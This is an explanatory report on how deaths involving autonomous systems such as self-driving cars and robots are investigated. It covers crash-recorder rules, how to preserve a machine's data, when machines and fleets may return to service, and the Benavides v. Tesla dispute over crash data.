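# Investigating and restarting autonomous systems after deaths

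## What must be decided after an autonomous system is linked to a death

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts for some period without a person directing each action. Examples include self-driving cars and some metro trains, weapons, medical devices and factory robots. When one may have contributed to a death, people have to save the evidence inside it, work out what it did and decide when it may run again. They must also decide what to do about every other machine that shares its design or software. They usually have to start this work before anyone knows what happened.

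### Implicated and caused

A machine is implicated in a death when it may have been involved but nobody has yet established that it was. The claim that it caused the death is a finding, which investigators can take a year or more to reach.

On Friday 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, near Houston, and ran into a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using the car's automated driving feature. By Monday, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had opened a special investigation. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that it was unclear what role, if any, the feature had played. Later that day, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the feature by pressing the accelerator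 all the way down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

He was right about the pedal, but he worked for the company with the most to lose, and the public had no independent check on his statement for another three weeks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, then published a preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). According to that account, data from the car indicated that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100%, overriding the system, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

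Even then, the cause was still undetermined. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, took the data to suggest that the software was not to blame, and the story's headline made the stronger claim that a human was steering. The NTSB had reported on the pedal and the speed but had published nothing on the steering, and it said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation.

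The significance of a system having been switched on depends on who was supposed to be driving. The engineering body SAE International sorts road vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, draws the main distinction between driver support features, where you are driving even with your feet off the pedals, and automated driving features, where you are not driving even if you are in the driver's seat.

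NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives legal definitions for Levels 2 to 5. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, despite its name. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to be ready as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions its makers designed it for, and Level 5 removes that limit. Levels 4 and 5 raise much the same questions after a death and can be grouped as full automation.

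With driver assistance, there are always at least two things to investigate, what the software did and whether the person supervising it did their part, and both may have failed. Full automation removes the supervising driver, but the machine may still have had little to do with the death. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him against a driverless Waymo taxi in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The taxi was implicated because investigators would want its recordings and would want to know whether it could have moved out of the way, but nothing in that account indicates that it caused the death.

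US reporting rules use the lower threshold. Under NHTSA's order, the companies it names must report a fatal crash within five days of hearing about it if the system was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if the car rejected it. The five days begin even if the company has heard only an unverified allegation in a lawsuit or news story. The agency's public guide to the rule, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, therefore warns that first reports may be incomplete.

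That is a sensible way to run an alarm, but people misread the totals. Over the past decade NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations into crashes of Teslas using self-driving or driver-assistance technology, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. These figures count crashes in which the technology was implicated, so they don't show how many deaths it caused.

### Three things people call restarting

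"Can we switch it back on?" may be a question about any of three acts.

An examination start-up means starting the recovered machine, or running a copy of its software, only to study it. Returning the machine to service means letting it do its normal work again. Returning the fleet to service means letting all machines in use that share the implicated design or software version do their normal work again.

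An invented case shows why the difference matters. A driverless forklift strikes and kills a night-shift worker in a warehouse. Its maker has 900 more of the same model in other warehouses, all running the same software, version 14.

The next morning, an engineer switches the forklift on to see what its cameras recorded. The forklift overwrites the oldest part of its log, connects to the warehouse's wireless network and installs version 15 of its software. Nobody is hurt, but the restart may have erased the record of the minute before the death and the program that was running at the time.

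Suppose the forklift failed to detect the worker because of glare from a lamp at the end of one aisle. A week later, the warehouse manager is short of a machine and puts the forklift back on the night shift. The lamp is still there, so a second person could die in the same place.

The maker had asked its other customers to park their forklifts, but now tells them they can use them again. The same fault can then kill people in 900 warehouses, some with worse lighting and more people on foot.

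Permission for one of these acts does not cover the others. A laboratory can start the forklift with its wheels off the ground and its radio disconnected while the case for releasing the fleet is still very weak. The fleet may also be back at work, with a proven fix, while the police are still holding the original forklift for a trial.

### What software changes

Copies of a program are identical, so if the fault lies in the code, every unit has had it since the code was installed, including units that have never given trouble. Physical parts can also share a defect, and carmakers were recalling vehicles for bad parts long before any car could steer itself, but even two brake cables from one factory differ slightly and wear differently.

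Two months before the Katy crash, NHTSA had raised a separate investigation of Tesla's system to a level that can lead to a recall. Condon put the number of vehicles at 3.2 million. That investigation began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. A car in a dry, sunny town might run for years without encountering such conditions, even if it shares the fault, so a clean record in most of a fleet is weaker evidence than it looks.

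The danger may depend on conditions, so a regulator can sometimes restrict the conditions in which the machines operate instead of stopping them entirely. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered all of Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, not to a death.

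A software update can remove the version that investigators need to study. After a mechanical failure, they can often compare the wreck with an identical machine. If the manufacturer has since updated the whole fleet, they can't make that comparison unless somebody kept a copy of the old version. NHTSA's reporting form has a field for the version of the automation feature, though companies may ask the agency to keep the entry confidential.

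The other is speed. A manufacturer can send new software to thousands of machines overnight, so nobody has to wait for a workshop appointment to get a fix. But a fix that is wrong, or that cures one fault and introduces another, also reaches those machines overnight.

### Who is involved and what they want

- The operator runs the machine from day to day: a taxi company, say, or a railway or a hospital. It wants the machine working again, and it often has possession of the machine and its maintenance records. With driver assistance this role usually falls to a private owner with a great deal at stake personally. The driver in Katy faces a manslaughter charge, according to KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026).
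- The manufacturer made the machine or its software, and may be the operator as well. It wants to find a real defect before someone else dies. It also wants to protect its name and limit what it pays, and these aims pull in different directions when the data look bad. Investigators need it all the same. Levine, in *When AVs crash, limited data access can impede investigations*, complained in 2018 that they had to rely on the carmaker and the technology supplier both for the data and for help in interpreting them.
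- The police secure the scene and look for a crime. They want evidence that will stand up in court, which inclines them to leave the machine switched off and locked away.
- The safety board wants to know why the death happened and how to prevent another. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order a fleet off the road.
- The regulator decides what may run. It wants to know quickly whether other people are in danger, and often has to act on partial evidence. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, its stated policy is to see that unsafe vehicles leave public roads or get a remedy.
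- The court decides on guilt or compensation, possibly years later. It needs evidence in the condition in which the first people on the scene found it, or a reliable account of every change since.
- The bereaved family want to know how their relative died, and often want somebody to answer for it. Avila's family sued both the driver and Tesla, as reported in ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). Families seldom hold any of the machine's data themselves, so they depend on other people having kept it.

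The parties involved depend on the type of system. After a death in a hospital, the regulator will be the one responsible for medical devices, and after a death involving a weapon, the armed forces may do much of this work themselves.

### Safety investigation and fault inquiry

A safety investigation is meant to find what caused a death and prevent a repeat. A fault inquiry, which may be criminal, civil or disciplinary, is meant to establish who is to blame or who must pay. Both start from the same wreckage and data.

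American law separates finding the cause of a death from assigning blame by limiting the NTSB's purpose. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* (2025), NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and they are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. In Britain, Part 3 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) similarly provides for inspectors who try to determine what caused an incident, and it expressly excludes establishing blame or liability from their purpose. The official text marks section 61 of the Act as "prospective", meaning that Parliament has passed it but it is not yet in force. *Beyond the green light*, from the law firm Shoosmiths, describes a government consultation on the new body, which is modelled on the existing British branches for air, rail and marine accidents.

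The usual argument for the separation is that engineers and witnesses speak more freely to someone who is not building a case against them. The two inquiries also cover different questions. In Katy, a jury may need to know little more than what the driver did and his state of mind. A safety investigator might also ask whether a car should accept full throttle on a 30 mph street that ends at a junction, which matters whatever the jury decides.

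In practice, the same organizations take part in both the safety investigation and the effort to establish blame. The sheriff's office that took the driver's statement is a formal party to the NTSB's investigation, and so is Tesla, which the family is suing. Parties give technical help under the board's direction, and the form they sign for the NTSB forbids them to withhold anything relevant. The British Act explicitly addresses some of the conflicts between the two. Inspectors may require the police to let them interview a suspect first. Their reports may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, but inspectors may not give an opinion on it.

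### The usual order of events

The steps below overlap considerably. A fleet may have to stop on the first day, long before anyone has examined the software, and people disagree about whether the investigation must end before the machines return to service.

1. The machine records data before and during the event. In a car, an event data recorder saves a few seconds around a crash.
2. The first people to reach the machine make it safe, and try not to destroy its volatile data, which disappear when the power fails or when newer data overwrite them.
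3. Everyone who holds evidence preserves it. Specialists make a forensic copy, an exact and verified copy of the stored data that investigators examine in place of the original. They also keep a chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it.
4. Investigators examine the software, including any learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples and not from rules that someone wrote out. They may use replay, which means feeding the recorded inputs to the same software version to see whether it behaves the same way.
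5. Safety investigators establish what the system did, and the fault inquiries decide who must answer for it.
6. The operator, the manufacturer or the regulator decides whether the rest of the fleet must stop. The alternative is an interim safeguard, a restriction or added protection that lowers the risk before anyone knows the cause.
7. Engineers find a fix and show that it works.
8. The machines return to service in stages. Between stages come hold points, which the operator may pass only when those responsible have accepted stated evidence.

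## What the system records before and during a fatal event

Investigators can recover only the data a machine was saving at the time. A recorder discards almost everything that passes through it, and the designers of most car recorders chose what to keep assuming a human would be driving.

### How a recorder works

An event data recorder usually shares a housing with the electronics that fire a car's airbags. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule that lengthened the recording time in American cars, describes the recorder's main parts: a small working memory, a permanent memory that keeps its contents without power, and one or more capacitors that hold enough charge to finish saving the data if the crash cuts off the battery.

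1. While the car is running, the unit writes readings such as speed into the working memory. Once that is full, each new reading replaces the oldest, so the memory holds the last few seconds and nothing before them.
2. A trigger marks the event. In the US this is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or other single-use restraint, whichever comes first.
3. The unit copies the buffered seconds, and its measurements of the crash itself, into permanent memory.
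4. If an airbag fired, the unit locks that record so that nothing can overwrite it.
5. If no airbag fired, the record stays unlocked and a later event can replace it.

If a car hits someone without deploying its airbags, another hard impact could therefore overwrite the record while the car's electronics are still on.

Machines that record video and laser scans can use the same loop with far more data. In an invented example, a delivery robot has 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of storage, and its sensors record 1 gigabyte a second. The storage is full after 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. The robot then erases the oldest second of data to make room for each new one. If it kills someone at noon and keeps running, it will have erased its recording of the death by 12:17.

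Compressing the data to a twentieth of its size would extend the 17 minutes to about five and a half hours. The designers could instead save only the 30 seconds around each trigger. Each event would take 30 gigabytes, leaving room for 33, but the system would have no lasting record of a death that set off no trigger.

### What American crash recorders keep

The federal standard, 49 CFR Part 563, sets rules for recorders but does not require manufacturers to fit them. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a recorder that complies. For the seconds before a crash, every recorder must save the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position and whether the brake was on. If it also saves engine speed, steering, anti-lock braking or stability control data, the same timing rules apply.

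For years, recorders had to cover the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. Researchers at Virginia Tech, working for NHTSA, found that this often left out the start of the driver's reaction. Recorders missed the moment the driver began to steer in 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. SAE International's recorder committee objected that few of the cases had steering data and that some older units could not detect small movements, so those percentages are uncertain. But the researchers also used studies that had recorded ordinary driving continuously, and found that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of cases. General Motors thought eight seconds was enough.

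Slow sampling also leaves gaps. A recorder that takes two readings a second can miss a driver stamping on the accelerator for a quarter of a second.

The 2024 rule raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, starting in September 2027. Manufacturers petitioned for more time, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) granted it. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, half from September 2029, three-quarters from September 2030 and all from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. Some new cars sold in 2030 may still lawfully record only five seconds.

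### Why a pedestrian's death may leave no record

Chen and Hynd (2025) warn in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report from the British transport research company TRL, that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger a crash recorder.

Suppose a 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg person at 60 km/h and carries them along. The car's momentum is now shared across 1,875 kg, so its speed falls to 60 × 1,800 ÷ 1,875 = 57.6 km/h. This change of 2.4 km/h is below the threshold of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Emergency braking at the same moment would reduce the speed by about another 5 km/h in that time, and the total would still fall just short. The impact can easily kill the pedestrian, but it changes the car's motion too little to trigger the airbags.

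The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, suggested to NHTSA that activation of automatic emergency braking should also count as a trigger. The agency replied that this was outside the scope of its rule.

### Who or what was driving

The readings that Part 563 requires don't show who or what was in control either. If a steering wheel turned ten degrees, the driver or an electric motor may have turned it. In the Katy crash, the accelerator reading of 100% suggested a foot on the pedal. If it had been zero, the readings could have fitted either a driver coasting or software driving.

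The NTSB supported the longer window but told NHTSA that fully understanding crashes involving driver assistance would take more pre-crash data than the standard requires. NHTSA agreed that more data might help but added no new data requirements, saying Congress had instructed it to settle the recording time. It left the question to a possible future rule. In 2026 a group from the engineering organization IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt an existing standard for recording whether a human or a machine was driving. NHTSA declined that request too, as outside the scope.

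Some manufacturers voluntarily save the status of adaptive cruise control or emergency braking. But Part 563 still does not require recorders to save whether a system such as Tesla's was on, even though investigators complained publicly eight years ago about having to depend on manufacturers for data.

### Recorders built for automated driving

Outside the US, regulators have mostly relied on a separate device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), to record who was in control. It keeps a log of time-stamped flags. According to Chen and Hynd, the main flags show whether the automated system was in control and when it asked a person to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre, or detected a collision or a severe fault. Certain events, including collisions too light to fire an airbag, also start a more detailed recording.

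UN Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a much broader rule, Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists it as applying to automated driving in cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Vehicles approved under it must carry a DSSAD, according to UN News (2026). The rule is not yet in force, but a UN official expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

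The accompanying UN advice, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, adds a flag for when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. Around a collision, the device should also save the vehicle's motion and sensor data. Before the vote, the working group on recorders agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A flag can show that the software was driving when a pedestrian died, but investigators need the images to judge whether the pedestrian was visible, and for how long.

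Regulation 185 would not have applied in Katy, because it covers automated driving and the Tesla had only driver assistance. The UN's ordinary crash-recorder rule, Regulation 160, may eventually fill that gap. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* would extend it to collisions with pedestrians and cyclists and to interventions by safety systems. GlobalAutoRegs reported that in June 2026 governments and industry were still arguing over how many readings per second to require.

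China's crash-recorder standard, GB 39732-2020, requires at least five seconds of data at two readings a second, according to SAE comments published by NHTSA. A separate Chinese standard, GB 44497-2024, covers automated-driving recorders.

The United States backed the new UN rules, according to CTV News. A month before the vote, NHTSA had explained that US support for a global regulation on these recorders would oblige the agency to begin its own rulemaking. The agency would have to consider the requirement but could still decide against it.

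### The manufacturer's own logs

The most detailed record is often one that no crash-recorder rule governs. An automated car must track surrounding objects and plan a path between them, and its manufacturer may log all of this, with camera footage, to improve the product. SAE's voluntary *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends 39 data elements to show what the system "saw" and "did" and which technical factors contributed to the event. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), also voluntary, offers common formats for such data, which it says should be collected because, with no human driver, the system could be the only witness.

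An investigator might use a log of this kind to determine whether the software never detected a pedestrian or detected and misclassified them. Investigators cannot determine this from a crash recorder or control flags. Even the best log does not include the trained model that turned the images into a decision, so investigators have to obtain the model separately.

A manufacturer's log may also be fragile. Ford told NHTSA that one of its 2007 models could record more than 20 seconds of data before a crash, but the engine control unit that recorded it had no reserve power and did not meet the survival requirements of Part 563. Cars also send some logs to the company's servers, and access to such data became a central dispute in the lawsuit over the 2019 Tesla crash that killed Naibel Benavides in Florida.

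### The ethical black box

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a count by US health researchers of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Most industrial robots work behind safety cages, but Winfield and colleagues expected accidents to become more common as robots moved into homes, hospitals and shops. They found no framework for investigating such accidents and proposed one built around an "ethical black box", which they named that because they think it would be unethical to leave it out.

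The box would log the robot's sensor readings, the commands its software sent to the motors, the motors' actual movements, and the software's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data would flow only from the robot to the box, so the box could not affect the robot's behaviour.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned this into a draft standard, version 0.1, and invited comments. Under the draft, one record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, and another indexes the stored data. The rest are operational records, which the box writes in a loop, replacing the oldest when it runs out of space. Each has a time stamp and a checksum, a short code computed from the contents that helps reveal corruption. Each also includes the robot's clock time, in case it differs from the recorder's. In one worked example,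 a wheeled robot logs its wheel angles, eight infrared readings and a decision to turn left, with the reason "obstacle detected".

The draft is weaker than that example suggests. The decision code and all sensor and motor readings are optional. Apart from the fields that identify and check the record, an operational entry has to contain only the time, so a manufacturer could comply and leave investigators with almost nothing. The draft also suggests recording motor and sensor readings only once every two seconds and a camera image once every ten, so a robot arm could strike someone and draw back between two entries.

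Storage still runs out. That schedule produces six records every ten seconds, so the 400 records in another of the draft's examples would cover about eleven minutes.

Winfield and colleagues propose four stages for the investigation: gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and put remedies in place. The analysis stage uses why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph of events and conditions, including things that should have happened but didn't. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have occurred without the earlier one.

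In an invented, non-fatal case, an elderly woman named Rose falls from a chair in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to call for help. The robot's black box has no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the sensors in her flat, and that its own sensors were producing bad data. Investigators learn the probable reason for the bad data by interviewing the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed in one of its main safety functions, largely because nearly every route to an alarm ran through the same hub.

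The case illustrates how a machine's faults can leave gaps in its log. If damaged sensors miss a fall, the log will miss it too, and investigators will have to ask witnesses such as the cleaner. But the researchers invented both the evidence and the answer, so the case doesn't test whether real investigators would succeed. They planned to test this by staging three accidents, involving a care robot, an educational or toy robot and an autonomous vehicle, with volunteers acting as victims, witnesses and investigators.

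The proposed team has five members. Three are independent: a lead investigator, an expert on how people and robots interact, and an expert on robot hardware and software. The others are a senior manager from the accident site and a senior engineer from the manufacturer, who know things the team needs but whose employers may be embarrassed by the findings.

### Privacy, storage and access

Longer recordings reveal more about how people drive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, told NHTSA that a 20-second window would capture a lot of driving behaviour unrelated to the cause of a crash. The agency replied that the recorders don't store personally identifiable data and overwrite nearly everything they record. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else who wants access needs consent,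 a court order or another listed exception, such as safety research that conceals the owner's identity. Exterior cameras raise a harder privacy problem because they also film passers-by who haven't consented.

Storing the basic readings is cheap. Twenty seconds of the three compulsory readings comes to 603 samples, or roughly 600 bytes, while the invented delivery robot would produce 20 gigabytes in the same time. NHTSA estimated that upgrading a recorder would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. The carmakers' alliance had estimated $5.40, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. The alliance also warned that some companies might disable their recorders, as the voluntary standard allows, if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA gave this risk as one reason for the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing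 that the changes needed little more than new software and a small amount of memory.

Investigators also need to be able to read the data. Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a download tool commercially available, and downloading leaves the original record unchanged. For automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives UN advice that DSSAD data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are in the vehicle or elsewhere. The American requirement covers only the crash recorder, so for camera footage and decision logs, investigators may still have to ask the company whose product they are investigating what the files mean.

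## Securing the machine without destroying its data

A recorder can save everything an investigator needs and then lose it within hours. The first people to reach the machine are usually there to free the injured, put out a fire or clear a road, and few of them have handled a robot's computer. Much of the published advice on treating a computer as evidence comes from hacking and fraud cases, where the computer doesn't control a machine that could move and injure someone.

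### From the rescue to the working copy

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), also known as RFC 3227, is one of the early guides. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. SP 800-86, which the US standards institute NIST issued in 2006, and ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, go further. All three are about computers and similar devices. For a machine that moves, the work goes roughly in this order.

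1. Rescue people. Responders cut, lift or push whatever they must, and write down afterwards what they moved. The position of a robot arm is evidence, but nobody should leave a person trapped under it for that reason.
2. Make stored energy safe. An electric car's battery stays charged after the car is off. Springs, capacitors and compressed air hold energy too, a raised arm can drop, and an airbag that didn't fire in the crash can still fire.
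3. Photograph the state of the machine: screens, warning lights, switches, cables and the position of moving parts. Brezinski and Killalea also advise noting how far the computer's clock is from the correct time. If a robot's clock is 40 seconds slow, its log won't match the security camera's until somebody corrects for it.
4. Cut the network links, so that nobody can change the machine from a distance. A phone fits in a shielded bag. A car needs a shielded room, or somebody has to disconnect its modem and keep the modem as evidence.
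5. Decide whether the power should be on or off.
6. Seal the doors, ports and computer housings, and start the chain of custody. Brezinski and Killalea want it to cover who found each item, who held or examined it and when, how they stored it, and how each transfer took place.
7. Copy the storage bit by bit.
8. Verify the copy with a hash, a stronger kind of checksum.
9. Examine only a second copy, made from the first. Analysis almost always changes something, if only the time at which somebody last opened a file.

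Securing a machine can interfere with preserving its data. Rescue crews often cut power to an electric car's computers unintentionally, because making the car safe may involve disconnecting the small battery that powers them. They are right to disconnect it, but investigators need to know when they did, or they may mistake a log that stops at that moment for a fault in the machine.

Cutting the network link can also lose evidence. Some machines upload their crash data to the manufacturer within minutes, and that copy is the only one left if the machine then burns. But if a machine deletes its own copy after a successful upload, cutting the link in time preserves that copy. Brezinski and Killalea add that a computer may have "deadman switches" that wipe evidence once it is offline, though they had in mind traps left by intruders, which are unlikely in a crashed taxi.

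For most machines, cutting the remote connection is probably the better choice, because people away from the scene could use it to change the evidence. Investigators should ask the manufacturer the same day to keep any data it has already received, though it may not be legally required to comply.

### Whether to leave the power on

A running machine holds its volatile data in working memory. This data may include the objects it is tracking, the commands queued for its motors and the key to its encrypted storage.

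A machine that is already off has lost the data in its temporary memory. The remaining data are in permanent storage, and starting the machine can change them. The machine may overwrite old log entries, install an update, or finish an interrupted upload and then delete the original.

Starting a machine, even briefly, may also destroy deleted files if it stores data in flash memory, as vehicles and robots usually do. When software deletes a file, it normally just marks the space as free, and the contents stay there until new data overwrites them. But the controller in a flash device may erase freed space on its own whenever it has power, to have it ready for new data.

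The right choice depends on how the first people on the scene find the machine.

- If it is off, leave it off. ISO/IEC 27037 has the same rule. With a car, somebody also has to make sure that an opened door, a key card in a pocket or a charging cable doesn't wake it.
- If it is running and safe to approach, stop it from moving, keep it powered and have a specialist collect the volatile data before anyone shuts it down. Brezinski and Killalea's order begins with what vanishes soonest: the processor's own small stores, then main memory and the list of running programs, then temporary files, then the disk.
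- If it is dangerous, or is destroying evidence, cut the power and accept the loss. An update in progress would justify this, and so would a recorder that is about to overwrite the death. The invented delivery robot kept only its last 1,000 seconds, so a specialist who arrived after ten minutes would have less than seven left.
- If nobody can tell, treat it as running and press nothing. A dark screen may only mean that the machine is asleep.

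NIST's guide also compares two ways of turning a computer off. An orderly shutdown lets the software close its files but may delete temporary ones. Pulling the plug keeps the temporary files but may corrupt files that were open.

All this depends on being able to read the memory of a running machine. On an office computer, a specialist can plug in a drive and run trusted tools from it instead of using the programs already on the machine, as Brezinski and Killalea recommend. A car's driving computer is usually locked against outside programs and may have no port for such a drive. An investigator who can't read the memory gains little by keeping the car on, and its software keeps writing data while it runs.

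It is also harder to tell whether a modern car is off than whether a desktop computer is, because the car contains dozens of small computers that sleep and wake at different times. A robot that is on can move, so leaving it powered may mean keeping people out of the room. Its cameras may also keep recording, and new footage of people standing around the body can overwrite the footage of the death.

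### Copying the storage and checking the copy

Investigators need a forensic copy of a chip, which takes every bit in order, including space marked as empty. An ordinary file copy leaves out everything the software has marked as deleted. In a vehicle, making a forensic copy may require taking the computer out, and sometimes removing the memory chip from its circuit board, which can damage the chip. Brezinski and Killalea recommend methods that independent experts can test and repeat. If removing the chip may ruin it, the nearest equivalent to repeating the work is to have experts from every side present when it is done.

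The hash then shows whether the copy is exact. SHA-256, a common method, turns any amount of data into a 256-bit code. A 64-gigabyte chip holds about 512 billion bits, and changing any one of them would change roughly half of the code's bits. The code has 2^256 possible values, a 78-digit number, so two different copies will not share one by accident. SHA-1, an older method, is weaker against deliberate fraud. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 code.

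A matching hash shows that the copy is the same as the chip was when it was copied, but not what happened to the chip before then. If a technician started the machine in June and an expert copied the chip in October, the hashes will match, and anything the June start-up erased will be missing from both the chip and the copy.

If the data is encrypted and the key is stored in another component, or only in the memory of the running machine, nobody may be able to read even an exact copy without the manufacturer's help.

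### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-documented dispute over such data began in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked vehicle and then struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, so he was still responsible for watching the road.

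After a crash, a Tesla of this kind packs its data into a single file, which the company calls a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla's servers. Tesla can use the file to make a video showing what the car detected and what its software was doing. *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (Electrek, 2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, puts the upload within about three minutes of the crash. The servers automatically confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, Washington Post) cites court testimony that this is standard practice for Teslas.

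From then on, Tesla had the only copy that anyone could open normally. The car's copy would survive until something overwrote or erased it.

#### The visit to the service centre

Corporal David Riso, investigating the death for the Florida Highway Patrol, asked Tesla for the data. According to Electrek, he testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what his letter should request. Tesla's reply did not include the snapshot.

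In June 2019, Riso took two of the car's computers to a meeting the lawyer had arranged at a Tesla service centre. They were the media control unit, which runs the centre screen, and the Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot. A technician plugged the media unit into a different Tesla and downloaded some data to a thumb drive. Riso told the jury that the technician described the file as corrupted, according to courtroom notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

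The technician later swore that he had never powered up the Autopilot unit. Tesla eventually acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the visit, and it withdrew his account. A later instalment of CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) reports his testimony that Tesla's legal team had written the sworn statement and that he hadn't reviewed it carefully enough. He also agreed that downloading Autopilot data was outside his expertise.

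That visit was an examination start-up with almost none of the protections it needed. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that powering on the unit starts several automatic processes, which can include software updates. These processes run on the same unit that held the deleted snapshot, and nobody had made a forensic copy before turning it on. Riso had watched the technician throughout and kept custody of the parts, but an observer can't see what the software is writing or deleting.

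#### Years without the snapshot

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. The fullest neutral account of what followed is Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 14 April 2025).

The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It told the court that its system normally files a snapshot under the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer, and then under a number for the trip. It had searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. The snapshot was still missing after hearings in March and May 2024.

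In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. To extract and interpret the contents, they turned to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such units apart and cloning their data.

Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to find out what it contained. The hacker strongly opposed this and told Thadani and Siddiqui that anyone who wanted to destroy the evidence would suggest exactly that. *Hide and Seek in the World of Autonomous Vehicle Discovery* (2025), by Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, tells a similar story about an unnamed manufacturer that wanted to plug the computer into a new vehicle and update its software. Schreiber labelled the article fiction, so it provides little evidence. Tesla may have had an innocent reason, if its tools could read the unit only when it was running.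 The objection still holds, because a well-meant update would also overwrite data.

Both sides eventually agreed on terms for access and inspected the computers together on 30 October 2024. The hacker opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents on his laptop. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion and a record showing that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along.

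The hacker did not testify at the trial, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, who interviewed him. Bloom's order refers only to the plaintiffs' experts and an unnamed consultant. Moore explained the data to the jury.

The hacker used the data to make a video of what the car had detected. The car registered a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, distances it would cover in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful" because he thought they showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

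#### What the judge decided

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Bloom to enter judgment against the company without a trial, or at least to treat the defect in Autopilot as proven. She refused both. She found too little evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and was not persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy any. She also noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, three months before trial.

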